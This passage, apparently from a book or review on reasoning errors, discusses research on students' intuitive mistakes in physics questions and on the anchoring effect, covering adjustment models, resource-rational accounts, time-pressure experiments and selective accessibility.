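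Even among students who had the list and had passed both easier questions, 22% chose the crossing. Of all the students who chose it with the list in front of them, more than half included at least one correct statement about velocity in their explanation. One student started from the fact that velocity is the slope but concluded that the velocities were equal where the lines crossed. These students may have used what they knew to justify a first answer, as the theory predicts. But students asked to build an explanation from a list of true statements may also include one because it sounds relevant. Only 7% used two or more of the three statements that together show why slope is velocity.

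### Height is quicker than slope

If people give a wrong answer because it comes to mind first, they should produce it faster than the right one. Heckler, Scaife and Sayre (2010), in *Response Times and Misconception-like Responses to Science Questions*, tested this with a single curve and two marked points. On the questions of interest, the higher point had the smaller slope, so comparing heights instead of slopes gave the wrong answer.

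Students answered questions about the same graphs in one of three settings. Some had to say where the slope was greater, others where a car was moving faster, and others where an electric field was stronger. The correct answer was always the point with the greater slope. The average scores were 94% for slope, 72% for the car and 47% for the electric field. On the electric field questions, most students got either everything right or everything wrong, and over 95% of the wrong answers named the higher point, so these were not guesses.

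The curves looked the same in all three settings, so the height of a point must have been equally eye-catching in each. The settings differed in whether students had to know for themselves to compare slopes, and in how familiar that fact was. Missing or shaky knowledge must therefore explain a good part of the difference.

Wrong answers about the car and the electric field typically came about half a second sooner than right ones. To see whether heights and slopes take different amounts of time to compare, Heckler and colleagues told 18 students which to compare and asked them to answer as quickly as they could without making mistakes. The students averaged 0.79 seconds for heights and 1.22 seconds for slopes, and were right more than 97% of the time on both.

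This explains why the wrong answers were faster, but not why students gave them. A student who firmly believed that the higher point has the stronger field would also compare heights and answer quickly. Heckler and colleagues therefore made half of a new group of 72 students wait three seconds before answering the electric questions, which is long enough to compare both heights and slopes. The students who waited scored 70%, and those who could answer at once scored 49%.

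A fixed misconception should persist after a three-second wait, so this result favours the view that students took the first usable comparison and stopped. But the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and during the wait the screen displayed an instruction to consider the answer carefully. The instruction may have caused part of the difference, perhaps by hinting that the obvious answer was wrong.

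In later experiments with similar graphs, many students could pick out the correct rule in writing but still compared heights when they saw a graph. Practice on many examples and an explicit statement of the rule both raised scores, but only practice had a large effect on how long students took to answer.

On some physics questions, wrong answers take longer than right ones. Lasry, Watkins and colleagues (2013) found this in *Response Times to Conceptual Questions*, when they timed students on the Force Concept Inventory, a standard multiple-choice test about forces and motion. They concluded that students do not choose the wrong options automatically. The graph questions may be unusual in having a wrong comparison that is so much easier than the right one.

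### Two boxes that do not move

In a pair of questions about friction, students give up reasoning that they used correctly moments before. In the first question, someone pushes a box on a rough floor with a horizontal force of 30 newtons, and the box stays at rest. Students compare the friction with the push. The horizontal forces on a box at rest must cancel, so the friction is also 30 newtons.

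The second question shows two identical boxes on different surfaces. Equal forces act on both, and both stay at rest, so the friction on each box equals the force applied to it and is the same for both. But the diagram gives the surfaces' coefficients of friction as 0.4 and 0.6, and many students say that the friction is greater where the coefficient is greater.

The coefficient sets only the largest friction a surface can provide before the box slides. Suppose each box weighs 100 newtons and the force on it is 30 newtons. The surfaces can resist up to 40 and 60 newtons, so neither box slides and the friction on both is 30 newtons.

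Kryjevskaia, Stetzer and Lê (2014), in *Failure to Engage*, used this pair of questions to separate what students know from how they reason. About 83% of students answered the one-box question correctly. Of those who reasoned correctly on it, more than 20% then relied on the coefficients in the two-box question. Three exercises meant to make students reflect on their reasoning did not help.

*Intuitive or rational?* (Kryjevskaia, Heron and Heckler, 2021) reports students' explanations that show some of the ways checking goes wrong. Some students argued that the coefficients must be relevant because the question gave them. Others cited the formula in which friction equals the coefficient times the force pressing the surfaces together, which holds only at the limit. One student said that people would probably think the friction was equal because neither box moves, but that the formula showed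 otherwise. This was not quite a failure to check, because the student considered the right argument but trusted the formula more, without knowing when it applied.

Speirs and colleagues tried a more direct remedy. They gave two groups the same list of true statements for the two-box question, but told one group as well that the coefficient of static friction is not relevant to the problem. In one course, 74% of students answered correctly with the extra statement and 55% without it. In another course, where students did worse overall, the figures were 38% and 27%.

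They then repeated the experiment with the one-box question first:

| One-box question | Correct on two boxes, without the extra statement | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer and right reasoning | 60% | 90% |
| Anything else | 39% | 41% |

This is the best evidence here that some students have the knowledge but fail to use it because a first answer gets in the way. The extra statement made almost no difference to students who had failed the one-box question, apparently because they had no other answer to replace the one it ruled out. If the statement worked only by nearly giving the answer away, it should have helped them too.

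Speirs and colleagues also conclude that information against the wrong answer helps more than information supporting the right one. Their evidence for this is less direct, because they added the supporting information to the graph question and the contrary information to the friction question, and the two questions differ in many other ways.

### Is it the feature or a false belief?

If the printed coefficients caused the friction mistake, students should stop making it when no coefficient is given. In one problem in *Assessing Student Expertise in Introductory Physics with Isomorphic Problems, Part II* (2016), students had to find the total force on a crate without being given a coefficient of friction. Almost half of them thought this was impossible. Many also failed to use an easier matching problem that had a rope in place of friction. Some said that friction, unlike the tension in a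 rope, has a special formula.

These students could not have fixed on a number that was not there. They seem to have believed that friction always depends on the coefficient. A habit of using the same wrong formula whenever friction comes up is hard to tell apart from a misconception, even if, as a defender of the dual-process account could argue, the word "friction" is enough to bring the formula to mind. In the graph question, most of the mistakes disappeared when the lines no longer crossed. A lasting false belief therefore explains more of the friction mistake than of the graph mistake.

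The two explanations can also work together. Gette, Kryjevskaia and colleagues (2018), in *Probing student reasoning approaches through the lens of dual-process theories*, changed their teaching of buoyancy to make the tempting first answer less attractive. Students did significantly better, although their understanding of buoyancy had not improved. So students can get a question wrong even when they have the knowledge to answer it, and a better score doesn't necessarily mean they have learned any physics.

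If limited checking causes these mistakes, people who habitually check their answers should make fewer of them. Kellar measured this habit with the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the answer is 5 cents. Among students who had answered the one-box question correctly, each extra point on the test multiplied the odds of success on the two-box question by 1.59. Over three points, the odds rise about fourfold, so if half of the students who scored zero succeeded, about 80% of those who scored three would.

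But the test may measure more than checking. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues timed 391 people on it and concluded, in *Slower is not always better* (2017), that unwillingness to spend time and effort plays only a limited part in poor scores. Students with high scores may be better at mathematics, or may know physics better than a single easy question can show.

Kellar also asked students to read an invented conversation between two students about the boxes, say how each speaker would answer, and then reconsider their own answer. More students changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, both among those with low reflection scores and among those with high ones. People who do not often check their first answer can evidently do so when prompted.

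None of these experiments shows whether a student who gets the two-box question wrong has skipped the checking or done it badly. The dual-process account is hard to refute because it can explain a fast wrong answer as no checking and a slow one as poor checking. In *Autonomous or analytical*, Rosen and Stetzer designed a randomised experiment to separate the two. It compares the usual question with a version on which students who check superficially can give a different answer from students who do not check at all.

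### How close this comes to anchoring

The children who used Rule I judged by the weights alone and left distance out of their answer, even after they had learned to notice it. In terms of the weighted average used for lists of traits, distance had a weight of zero. The children overweighted one quantity, but nothing suggests that they were anchored. Anchoring would have meant forming an answer from the weights and then adjusting it too little for distance.

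The question about crossing lines is closer to an anchoring experiment. Time B is a possible answer, as an anchor usually is, and almost everyone looks there first. The three-second wait, though used with a different graph, also had the effect we would expect if people stop too early. The coefficients in the friction question are less like anchors because they are not forces, so no student could give 0.4 or 0.6 as the answer. Instead, they lead students to the wrong method.

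The tasks also differ in the answers they allow. An estimate of a river's length can move part of the way towards an anchor, but a student can't choose a time 40% of the way from A to B. When 40% of a class chooses the crossing, those students are wholly wrong and the rest are unaffected. The same split could lie behind an average in a numerical experiment. If 40% of people repeated the anchor and the others ignored it, the mean estimate would move 40% of the way to the anchor, just as it would if everyone had moved by that much, so researchers need the individual answers to tell the two cases apart.

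## The freezing point of vodka: adjusting from a known value

Few people know the freezing point of vodka, but most know that water freezes at 0°C and that vodka freezes at a lower temperature. They can start at 0°C, move down, and stop when they reach an answer that seems reasonable. Vodka that is 40% alcohol freezes at about −27°C.

The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich call a starting value like this a self-generated anchor. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), they define it as a value that people supply themselves, knowing it is wrong but close to the right answer. People who are asked when George Washington became president may likewise start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and move forward. Researchers use the term provided anchor for one that comes from outside, like the number on the wheel of fortune.

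### Signs that people adjust

Around 2000, many researchers thought that anchoring involved no adjustment. Epley and Gilovich disagreed in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001). When participants described how they reached their answers, they mentioned adjusting only from anchors they had generated themselves, not from numbers the experimenter had provided.

People can be wrong about how they think, so Epley and Gilovich also tried to influence adjustment indirectly, by having people nod or shake their heads as they answered. People usually nod when they accept something, so if they adjust by testing one value after another, nodding should make them accept a value sooner and stop closer to the anchor. Those who nodded did stop closer to the anchor, but again only when they had generated the anchor themselves.

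Epley and Gilovich (2005) reported that paying people for accuracy, or warning them about anchoring, made them move further from self-generated anchors but not from provided ones. The warning result came from only 48 people. Norris (2019) repeated that study with groups of 207, 195 and 197 people and found no consistent effect.

Epley and Gilovich found in 2006 that people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy thinking hard, adjusted more. A later study did not replicate this result either, according to *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024). Individual anchoring scores are so unreliable that such a link would be hard to detect even if it existed.

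It is harder to show that people adjust too little when they generate their own anchors, because researchers can't assign those anchors at random. Someone who answers −12°C may have stopped adjusting too early, or may believe that vodka freezes at −12°C. *Are adjustments insufficient?* therefore compared people who started from different anchors, and also compared estimates with the true answers. Both comparisons showed that people tended to adjust too little.

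### Stopping at the first plausible answer

Epley and Gilovich proposed a reason for this in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006). People usually find a whole range of answers plausible, and they stop adjusting once they reach the near edge of that range. Suppose someone thinks vodka could freeze anywhere between −12°C and −36°C, and moves down four degrees at a time (these numbers are invented):

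| 0°C | −4°C | −8°C | −12°C | −24°C | −36°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Too warm | Too warm | Plausible, so stop | Middle of the range | Coldest plausible value |

This person answers −12°C, although the middle of their own range is −24°C. Someone with the same beliefs who started at −60°C and moved up would answer −36°C, which is 24 degrees lower. Both people stop at the first value that seems good enough. The physicist Raymond Birge described a similar habit in physicists, who stop looking for errors once their result agrees with the accepted one.

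On this account, people who know more should be less anchored. A chemist who finds only −26°C to −28°C plausible has to adjust from 0°C down to −26°C before reaching an acceptable answer. This agrees with Jacowitz and Kahneman's finding that anchoring was stronger on questions where people were less certain, though their participants were given anchors rather than generating their own.

People might also stop early because a large move feels extreme, whether or not the value they have reached seems plausible. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports that people adjusted less from an anchor when they were first asked whether the outcome would fall within a smaller distance of it, rather than a larger one. For example, moving 12 degrees might feel like a lot to someone who has just thought about a difference of five. The near-edge account can explain this only if the earlier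 question changed which answers people found plausible.

### The process as a loop

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, describe adjustment as a loop. A person tests whether the current value is plausible. If it isn't, they move by some amount and test again, and they leave the loop when a value passes. The total adjustment after a time t is then:

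adjustment = ⌊t ÷ pause⌋ × step size, if t is less than number of steps × pause

adjustment = number of steps × step size, if t is equal to that or longer

The pause is the time each step takes, and the brackets mean rounding down, since an unfinished step doesn't count. In the vodka example, the step size is 4 degrees and the number of steps is 3. If each step takes two seconds, then after five seconds the person has finished two steps and reached −8°C. After six seconds they reach −12°C and stop.

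So a time limit should strengthen anchoring only if it interrupts people before they would have stopped adjusting. In this example, a three-second limit would leave the person at −4°C, but a ten-second limit would have no effect. The formula doesn't specify in advance how long a step takes, so it is hard to refute with any one time limit.

The assumption of equal steps is probably too simple. Röseler and colleagues reanalysed an earlier price-negotiation experiment in which people recorded each adjustment, and found that the steps became smaller as people went on.

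### Knowing which way to move

Every step in the formula moves away from the anchor. This makes sense for vodka, since hardly anyone thinks it freezes above 0°C. But people who are asked to compare the population of Colorado with 10 million may not know whether to adjust up or down.

Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, argued that uncertainty about the direction of adjustment explains why payment seemed to increase adjustment only from self-generated anchors. A person who is unsure whether the answer is above or below the anchor may guess on one side and then worry that they have gone too far. Offered money for accuracy, they may adjust back towards the anchor, so the distance between anchor and estimate does not grow.

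Simmons and colleagues first checked whether people have this worry. After the Colorado question, 31% of those who had to guess the direction thought they had adjusted too little, compared with 48% of those who knew the population was below 10 million.

In the main experiment, 249 students answered ten questions with provided anchors. Half of the students learned whether each answer was above or below its anchor, and half had to decide for themselves. Some students in each group could win $100 for being the most accurate. The prize reduced the anchoring index on all ten questions when students knew the direction, but had no overall effect when they did not. The key statistical test only just reached significance, but three further experiments had similar results.

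Even without the prize, the average index was 0.32 for students who knew the direction and 0.51 for those who did not, probably because nobody who knows the direction moves the wrong way. This may also explain the smaller shifts in the Many Labs replication, which gave people the direction too.

Simmons and colleagues then gave a self-generated anchor the same effect as a provided one. They asked some people for the highest human body temperature ever recorded, and others for the average body temperature of a bobcat. Both groups were likely to start from normal human temperature, 98.6°F, but only the first knew whether to adjust up or down. After giving an estimate, people could revise it for a chance to win a $100 gift card.

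The analysis included 225 people who knew normal human temperature and said they had thought of it. When they revised their estimates, those estimating the human record moved further from 98.6°F, and those estimating the bobcat's temperature moved back towards it. Both groups had supplied the same anchor themselves, so the difference must come from the question. It is probably due to how sure people were about which way to adjust. They rated their certainty at 8.35 out of 9 for the human record and 3.90 for the bobcat.

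These results undermine the idea that people adjust only from anchors they supply themselves. They also mean that if paying people for accuracy doesn't reduce anchoring, as in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment, that isn't good evidence that people don't adjust.

### When stopping early is the best choice

Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman argue in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2017) that people who stop before reaching their best answer may be using limited time well rather than making a mistake. They call their model resource-rational because it calculates what a person should do given that thinking takes time.

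In the model, a person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small random change to their estimate. If the new value is more probable, given what they know, they accept it. If it is less probable, they accept it only some of the time. For example, someone at −12°C who thinks −8°C is half as likely will move back to −8°C half the times they consider it. This procedure is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman had already used it in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* to study the trade-off between time and accuracy.

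After enough steps, the starting point no longer matters and the estimates reflect only what the person believes. But each step takes the same time, while the error falls by roughly the same proportion at each step, so each step removes less error than the one before. The best number of steps is the one that minimises:

total cost = expected cost of the error + number of steps × cost of one step

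Suppose that a person would settle on −24°C if they had unlimited time, and that each step halves the remaining distance. This leaves out the randomness of the real model. Let one degree of error cost one point:

| Steps | Answer | Error | Total cost if a step costs 2 | Total cost if a step costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0°C | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | −12°C | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| 2 | −18°C | 6 | 10 | 14 |
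| 3 | −21°C | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 4 | −22.5°C | 1.5 | 9.5 | 17.5 |

Suppose the person loses 1 point for each degree of error. If they also lose 2 points for each step, they should stop after three steps and answer −21°C, because a fourth step would remove only 1.5 degrees of error. If they lose 4 points for each step, they should stop after two steps, at −18°C. A larger penalty for error means they should go on for longer. If they lose 2 points for each degree of error and 2 points for each step, the best number of steps is four.

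In this model, people choose the number of steps in advance to suit the kind of question, rather than stopping at the first plausible value. After three halvings, an eighth of the original distance remains, so an anchor twice as far away leaves twice the error. Someone who stops at the first plausible value gives the same answer from any starting point on the same side of their range. In the earlier example, they would say −12°C whether they started from 0°C or 24°C.

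The model fits existing results fairly well. It gives an average anchoring index of 0.53 for Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, compared with the actual 0.48. For 19 of Epley and Gilovich's questions with self-generated anchors, it reproduces the finding that people covered about 81% of the distance to the correct answer. But nobody observed the steps, and Lieder and colleagues chose the model's step size and time cost to match these results. Almost any amount of adjustment can look optimal if we can choose the time cost afterwards.

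### Charging for time and for errors

A better test is to set the costs beforehand and see whether people respond to them. The same four researchers did this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018). Participants saw a bus timetable, ten examples of when the bus had actually left, and the time at which a person reached the stop. They then clicked on a timeline to predict when that person would depart. Each prediction earned:

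points = 100 − (error cost × size of error) − (time cost × seconds taken)

Participants lost either 0 or 10 points for each unit of error and either 0 or 30 points for each second they took, but their score could not fall below zero. With both penalties in force, someone who took one second and was wrong by two units earned 100 − 20 − 30 = 50 points.

The first experiment analysed data from 24 people and gave them no anchor. The second analysed data from 43 people, who had to say whether the departure would be before or after a given time before they predicted it. Lieder and colleagues measured adjustment by how closely the predictions followed the actual departure times. A value of 100% would mean that predictions were, on average, one minute later for each minute that the actual departure was later.

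| Costs | Adjustment without a provided anchor | Adjustment with a provided anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people adjusted more when errors were costly and less when time was costly, as the model predicts. This is consistent with Simmons and colleagues' conclusion that incentives can affect adjustment from provided anchors.

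However, the percentages do not show how anchored people were. The computer drew each departure time at random from the times that were possible after the person arrived, so the best predictions would have stayed near the middle of the likely times. Those predictions would look like incomplete adjustment on this measure even without any anchoring.

The provided anchors had only a small effect. In the researchers' example, the two buses leave 20 minutes apart, and the low and high anchors were each three minutes after a scheduled departure. Predictions averaged 10.03 minutes with the low anchor and 12.06 minutes with the high one. That two-minute difference, divided by the roughly 20 minutes between the anchors, gives an index of about 0.1, compared with 0.36 for the wheel of fortune.

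The differences between conditions are more informative, but they could have a simpler cause. When participants were penalized heavily for time but not for errors, their best strategy was to click anywhere as fast as possible. Careless clicks would also weaken the link between predictions and departure times. So the experiments show that people trade accuracy for speed when the incentives favor it, but not that they do it by taking fewer steps away from an anchor.

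### Thirty rivers in two minutes

Röseler and colleagues ran four preregistered studies, with 898 participants in total, to test whether time limits strengthen anchoring. They found no such effect in any of the studies. The average correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of 30 rivers. For each river they saw a hint that the true length was above or below a certain number, which was either about half or twice the true length. The researchers analysed only the first six rivers, including the Volga and the Rio Grande, because these had shown the strongest anchoring in a pretest. Each person saw high anchors for three of these rivers and low anchors for the other three. Their anchoring score was their average estimate for the high-anchor rivers minus their average for the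 low-anchor rivers. The two sets of rivers had about the same average length, so without anchoring the score should have been near zero.

About half of the participants had no time limit. The others had two minutes for all 30 rivers, which was less than the fastest person in the pretest had needed. The average anchoring score was 1,507 kilometres without the limit and 1,629 with it. The standardised difference was only 0.09, and its confidence interval, from −0.20 to 0.38, excludes the 0.5 that the researchers had expected.

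Röseler and colleagues acknowledge that the time pressure may have been too weak. People with the time limit finished in a median of 124 seconds, compared with 266 for those without it. They agreed much more strongly than the others with the statement "I felt time pressure" (a standardised difference of 1.53), but no more strongly with "I hurried up", which was the planned check on whether the limit had worked.

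The number of rivers they completed may explain this. Most people with the limit got through only 12 to 17 rivers, at roughly seven to ten seconds each, while almost everyone without it got through all 30, at about nine seconds each. The limited group seem to have finished sooner mainly because they answered fewer questions. They may have rushed the first six rivers and slowed down later, but the totals give little reason to think they had much less time to adjust on each one.

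The other three studies limited the time for each answer, which avoids this problem but brought others:

- In the second study, 290 people estimated distances between cities by clicking on a line, with between 4 and 22 seconds per question. High anchors led to lower estimates than low anchors did, the opposite of the usual effect. People knew which side of the anchor the answer was on, so anyone who clicked at random on that side of the line could easily have gone too far.
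- In the third study, 60 people saw a grid of letters for two seconds and chose between two possible counts of the letter "b", sometimes with only one second to answer. The anchors had no detectable effect, so there was nothing for time pressure to strengthen. The researchers had planned for 100 people.
- In the fourth study, 368 people answered three of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, such as the top speed of a house cat. A limit of seven seconds cut the average answering time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2. Anchoring was strong, but no stronger under the limit.

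The fourth study is the best evidence against the time prediction, because the anchors influenced people's answers and people did answer faster. But the anchor was another person's answer, with no indication of whether the true value was higher or lower. According to Simmons and colleagues, more thinking need not take people further from the anchor in this situation. The river study gave the direction but may not have reduced the time spent on each river. The experimenters provided the anchors in all four studies, so none tested a question like the one about vodka.

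Röseler and colleagues conclude that people do not simply move away from an anchor in one direction, and suggest a model in which people go back and forth. The resource-rational model already allows steps in both directions, but it still predicts that people with time for fewer steps will stay closer to the anchor on average. The fourth study is therefore evidence against it too, unless a few seconds are enough for all the steps people would take.

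### Watching the eyes

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, recorded people's eyes as they made estimates. They reasoned that adjustment takes effort, so it should widen the pupils and reduce blinking. They expected selective accessibility, in which an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, to make people search faster instead, with more and larger eye movements and less time looking at the relevant information.

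In the first experiment, 97 people answered general-knowledge questions, estimated prices of products shown with customer reviews, and estimated how many things were in a picture. Only some of them saw anchors. On the price and picture questions, those who saw an anchor moved their eyes more often and further, and spent less time looking at the relevant parts of the screen. Yu and colleagues interpret this as selective accessibility.

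The signs of effort were weaker. On the price questions, people with an anchor blinked slightly less, and their pupils were larger, though not significantly (p = 0.086). Neither sign appeared on the other two kinds of question.

In the second experiment, 31 people answered general-knowledge questions with anchors at three distances from the typical answer. When the anchor was further away, they adjusted more, took longer, had wider pupils and blinked less. We would expect this if a longer adjustment takes more effort. But an extreme anchor might also surprise people or make them doubt their own knowledge, and they did report less confidence. The larger adjustments are also weak evidence, since a simple weighted average would move further from a more distant anchor too.

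The evidence for selective accessibility has a similar gap. People given an anchor had already looked at the picture while comparing it with the anchor, so they may have needed less time with it afterwards. Eye movements also show only where people looked and for how long, not whether the facts that came to mind fitted the anchor.

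## The height of the Brandenburg Gate: what a comparison brings to mind

An anchor could shift an estimate without any adjustment, by changing which facts come to mind. Strack and Mussweiler proposed this explanation, called selective accessibility, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), partly because anchors work even when they are plausible answers. In an earlier study by Northcraft and Neale, people valued a house after seeing one of four listing prices between $65,900 and $83,900, and the price they saw influenced their valuations. The real listing price was $74,900, so all four were reasonable, and someone looking for the nearest plausible value would have had no need to adjust.

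### How testing an answer could change it

According to Strack and Mussweiler, someone asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles treats that figure as a possible answer and looks for facts that would fit it, such as that the river runs from the north of the United States to the south. Someone asked to compare the river with 200 miles may think only of the stretch through Louisiana. When both then estimate the river's length, they most easily recall the facts they have just used, so the first person gives a higher number.

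Research outside anchoring supports both steps. People often test an idea by looking for evidence that fits it. Recently using one piece of knowledge also makes related knowledge easier to retrieve, an effect called priming. For example, people recognise the word "robin" faster if they have just seen the word "bird".

An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from adjustment. Someone knows six facts about the river, three suggesting a length of 600 miles and three suggesting 1,800. If they think of all six, the average is 1,200 miles. After the high anchor, they think of all three high facts but only one of the low ones, and the average is (3 × 1,800 + 600) ÷ 4 = 1,500. The anchor of 3,000 affects only which facts the person thinks of and is not itself part of the calculation.

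If this is right, an anchor should have little effect on a second question to which those facts don't apply. People who had to search for facts during the comparison should find it easier to make the estimate. Thinking of the two missing facts that suggest a low number should bring the estimate back to 1,200.

### Height and width

To test the first prediction, Strack and Mussweiler recruited 32 students in a university cafeteria and gave each a chocolate bar for taking part. Half the students answered questions about the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin and half about Cologne Cathedral. Each student compared the building's height or width with an anchor, then estimated either the same dimension or the other one. For instance, a student might say whether the Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, then estimate its width.

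As Jacowitz and Kahneman had done, the researchers set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of the answers from a separate group, here of 28 people. The instructions said that the numbers were random. The last column below is the anchoring index, calculated from means instead of medians:

| Building and second question | Anchors (metres) | Mean after low anchor | Mean after high anchor | Index |
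|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, same dimension | 25 and 150 | 30.0 | 82.5 | 0.42 |
| Gate, other dimension | 25 and 150 | 32.3 | 45.0 | 0.10 |
| Cathedral, same dimension | 60 and 320 | 88.8 | 272.5 | 0.71 |
| Cathedral, other dimension | 60 and 320 | 101.3 | 105.5 | 0.02 |

Changing the dimension removed most of the effect. The difference was statistically significant, but each condition had only eight people, or about four for each building.

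Larger studies have had similar results. Schley and Weingarten found reduced or no anchoring when the anchor came from a different dimension than the judgement. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of their paper, reports that changing the dimension also mattered in a preregistered metastudy.

This is good evidence against the idea that a number affects estimates simply because it is still on people's minds, since 150 should then influence estimates of width as much as estimates of height. It is weaker evidence for selective accessibility, because insufficient adjustment predicts the same result. Someone estimating a width has no reason to start from a height and adjust.

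### Antarctica and Hawaii

In the second study, another 32 students answered a comparative question about one thing and then estimated either the same thing or something very different. When both questions were about the average winter temperature in the Antarctic, estimates moved towards the anchor as usual, averaging −38.8°C after an anchor of −20°C and −51.5°C after one of −50°C.

When the second question was about winter in Hawaii, the order reversed. Students estimated 22.3°C after the warmer Antarctic anchor and 23.3°C after the colder one. The same happened when they compared Aristotle's year of birth with an anchor and then estimated Kant's. On average, they put Kant's birth at about 1736 after the later anchor, 90 BC, and about 1773 after the earlier one, 600 BC.

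Strack and Mussweiler explain this as contrast. Facts about the Antarctic don't help people judge the temperature in Hawaii, so people use the Antarctic as a standard of comparison, and Hawaii seems warmer next to a colder Antarctic. But the difference for Hawaii was only one degree, with eight people in each condition. The significant result was that anchors had a different effect when the object changed. They did not report a separate test of whether the contrast itself was more than chance.

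The explanation is also very flexible, because it allows an anchor to attract an estimate, repel it or leave it unchanged, depending on how well the retrieved facts apply to the second question. Researchers can show it to be wrong only if they decide how well the facts apply before seeing the estimates. Strack and Mussweiler chose Hawaii because it was so unlike the Antarctic, but they had no rule for how different two things must be before an anchor repels estimates instead of attracting them.

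### Could the Elbe be 45,000 kilometres long?

People have to think about the river Elbe to decide whether it is longer than 890 kilometres, but they can reject 45,000 kilometres just by knowing that no river is that long. Strack and Mussweiler therefore predicted that an absurd anchor would make the comparison quicker but the estimate that followed slower, because people would not already have facts about the Elbe in mind.

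They timed 67 students on eight pairs of questions, after 14 pairs for practice. The plausible anchors were about one standard deviation from the average guess of an earlier group, and most of the absurd ones were more than ten. These are the approximate typical times, converted back from the logarithms in the paper:

| Anchor | Comparison | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 7.2 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
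| Absurd | 6.5 seconds | 6.6 seconds |

The times fit the prediction, but they also fit adjustment, because people have further to go from an absurd anchor. A second result is harder to explain by adjustment. With plausible anchors, people who spent longer on the comparison tended to spend less time on the estimate, as they should if they had already done some of the work, though the correlation was only −0.21. With absurd anchors, the correlation was close to zero.

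Selective accessibility doesn't fully explain the estimates themselves. The absurd anchors influenced people at least as much as the plausible ones, although the theory implies that they should have brought few relevant facts to mind. Strack and Mussweiler suggest that people may adjust from an absurd anchor to the nearest value they find acceptable, then either give that value as their answer or test it in turn. The theory therefore still needs something like adjustment to explain part of the effect.

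Even this doesn't easily explain the answers about the Elbe. After the anchor of 45,000 kilometres, the average estimate was about 10,100 kilometres, which is longer than any river on Earth and almost nine times the Elbe's true length of 1,165. No fact about rivers supports such an answer. But only about 17 people answered each version of the question, so a few wild guesses could have produced that average.

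### New York in summer and winter

Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, tested more directly whether it matters which facts an anchor brings to mind. They asked people to compare New York's average annual temperature with 102°F or −4°F, and then to estimate its temperature in summer or winter. The high anchor raised estimates for winter but not summer, and the low anchor lowered estimates for summer but not winter, compared with people who made no comparison.

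Their explanation is that 102°F makes people think of New York in summer. Someone estimating the summer temperature would have thought of summer anyway, so the anchor adds nothing. But someone estimating the winter temperature now has summer facts in mind that they would not otherwise have used. If an anchor changed only how people use the units, it should have affected both seasons.

But a weighted average gives a similar pattern, because an anchor moves an estimate less when the two are already close. Suppose people would estimate 80°F for summer and 35°F for winter without an anchor, and give the anchor a weight of 0.1 (these numbers are invented). The high anchor raises the winter estimate by 6.7 degrees and the summer estimate by only 2.2. The low anchor lowers the summer estimate by 8.4 degrees and the winter estimate by 3.9. A study could easily miss the smaller shifts.

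### Arguing against the anchor

If anchoring comes from a one-sided set of facts, people should be able to reduce it by thinking of reasons the anchor is wrong. Psychologists had already used this technique, called considering the opposite, against overconfidence.

*Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) proposed a mechanism much like selective accessibility, in which an anchor draws attention to the features it shares with what people are judging. In one of the paper's experiments, people said whether the chance of a Republican winning the next presidential election was above or below the last two digits of their social security number. Anchoring was significant among those who then listed a reason that agreed with the anchor, or no reason, but not among those who listed a reason that went against it.

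Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tried the remedy on 60 car experts (44 mechanics and 16 dealers). An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to their workplace, said that his girlfriend had dented it, and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told some experts that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 German marks, and others about 5,000, and asked whether that was too high or too low. Then he asked what they thought it was worth.

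Before asking for the estimate, he told half of the experts that a friend had called his figure too high (or too low, if it was the low one), and asked what argued against it. These are the average valuations, with 15 experts in each group:

| | Anchor of 2,800 marks | Anchor of 5,000 marks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Reasons against the anchor | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

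Listing reasons cut the 1,043-mark difference by two thirds. That difference was a large share of the car's value, since an independent expert had said that a dealer would pay 3,300 marks for the car and sell it for 4,500. The experts could see and inspect the car, which shows that anchoring can affect experienced people even when they have good information.

Mussweiler and colleagues considered whether the experts had just been polite. A mechanic may not want to tell a customer that his car is worth far less than he thinks, and a request for objections gives him permission to say so. But politeness can't explain why the remedy also raised valuations after the low anchor, since few owners mind hearing that their car is worth more. Experts who gave more reasons against the high anchor also tended to give lower valuations, though this correlation was not quite significant. It could also arise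 because experts who already thought the car was worth little had more objections to a high price.

A second opinion is a simpler possible explanation, separate from politeness. The experts who gave reasons had also just heard that the owner's friend disagreed with the figure. The friend's opinion pointed away from the anchor in both groups, so it could have reduced the effect even if the reasons did nothing.

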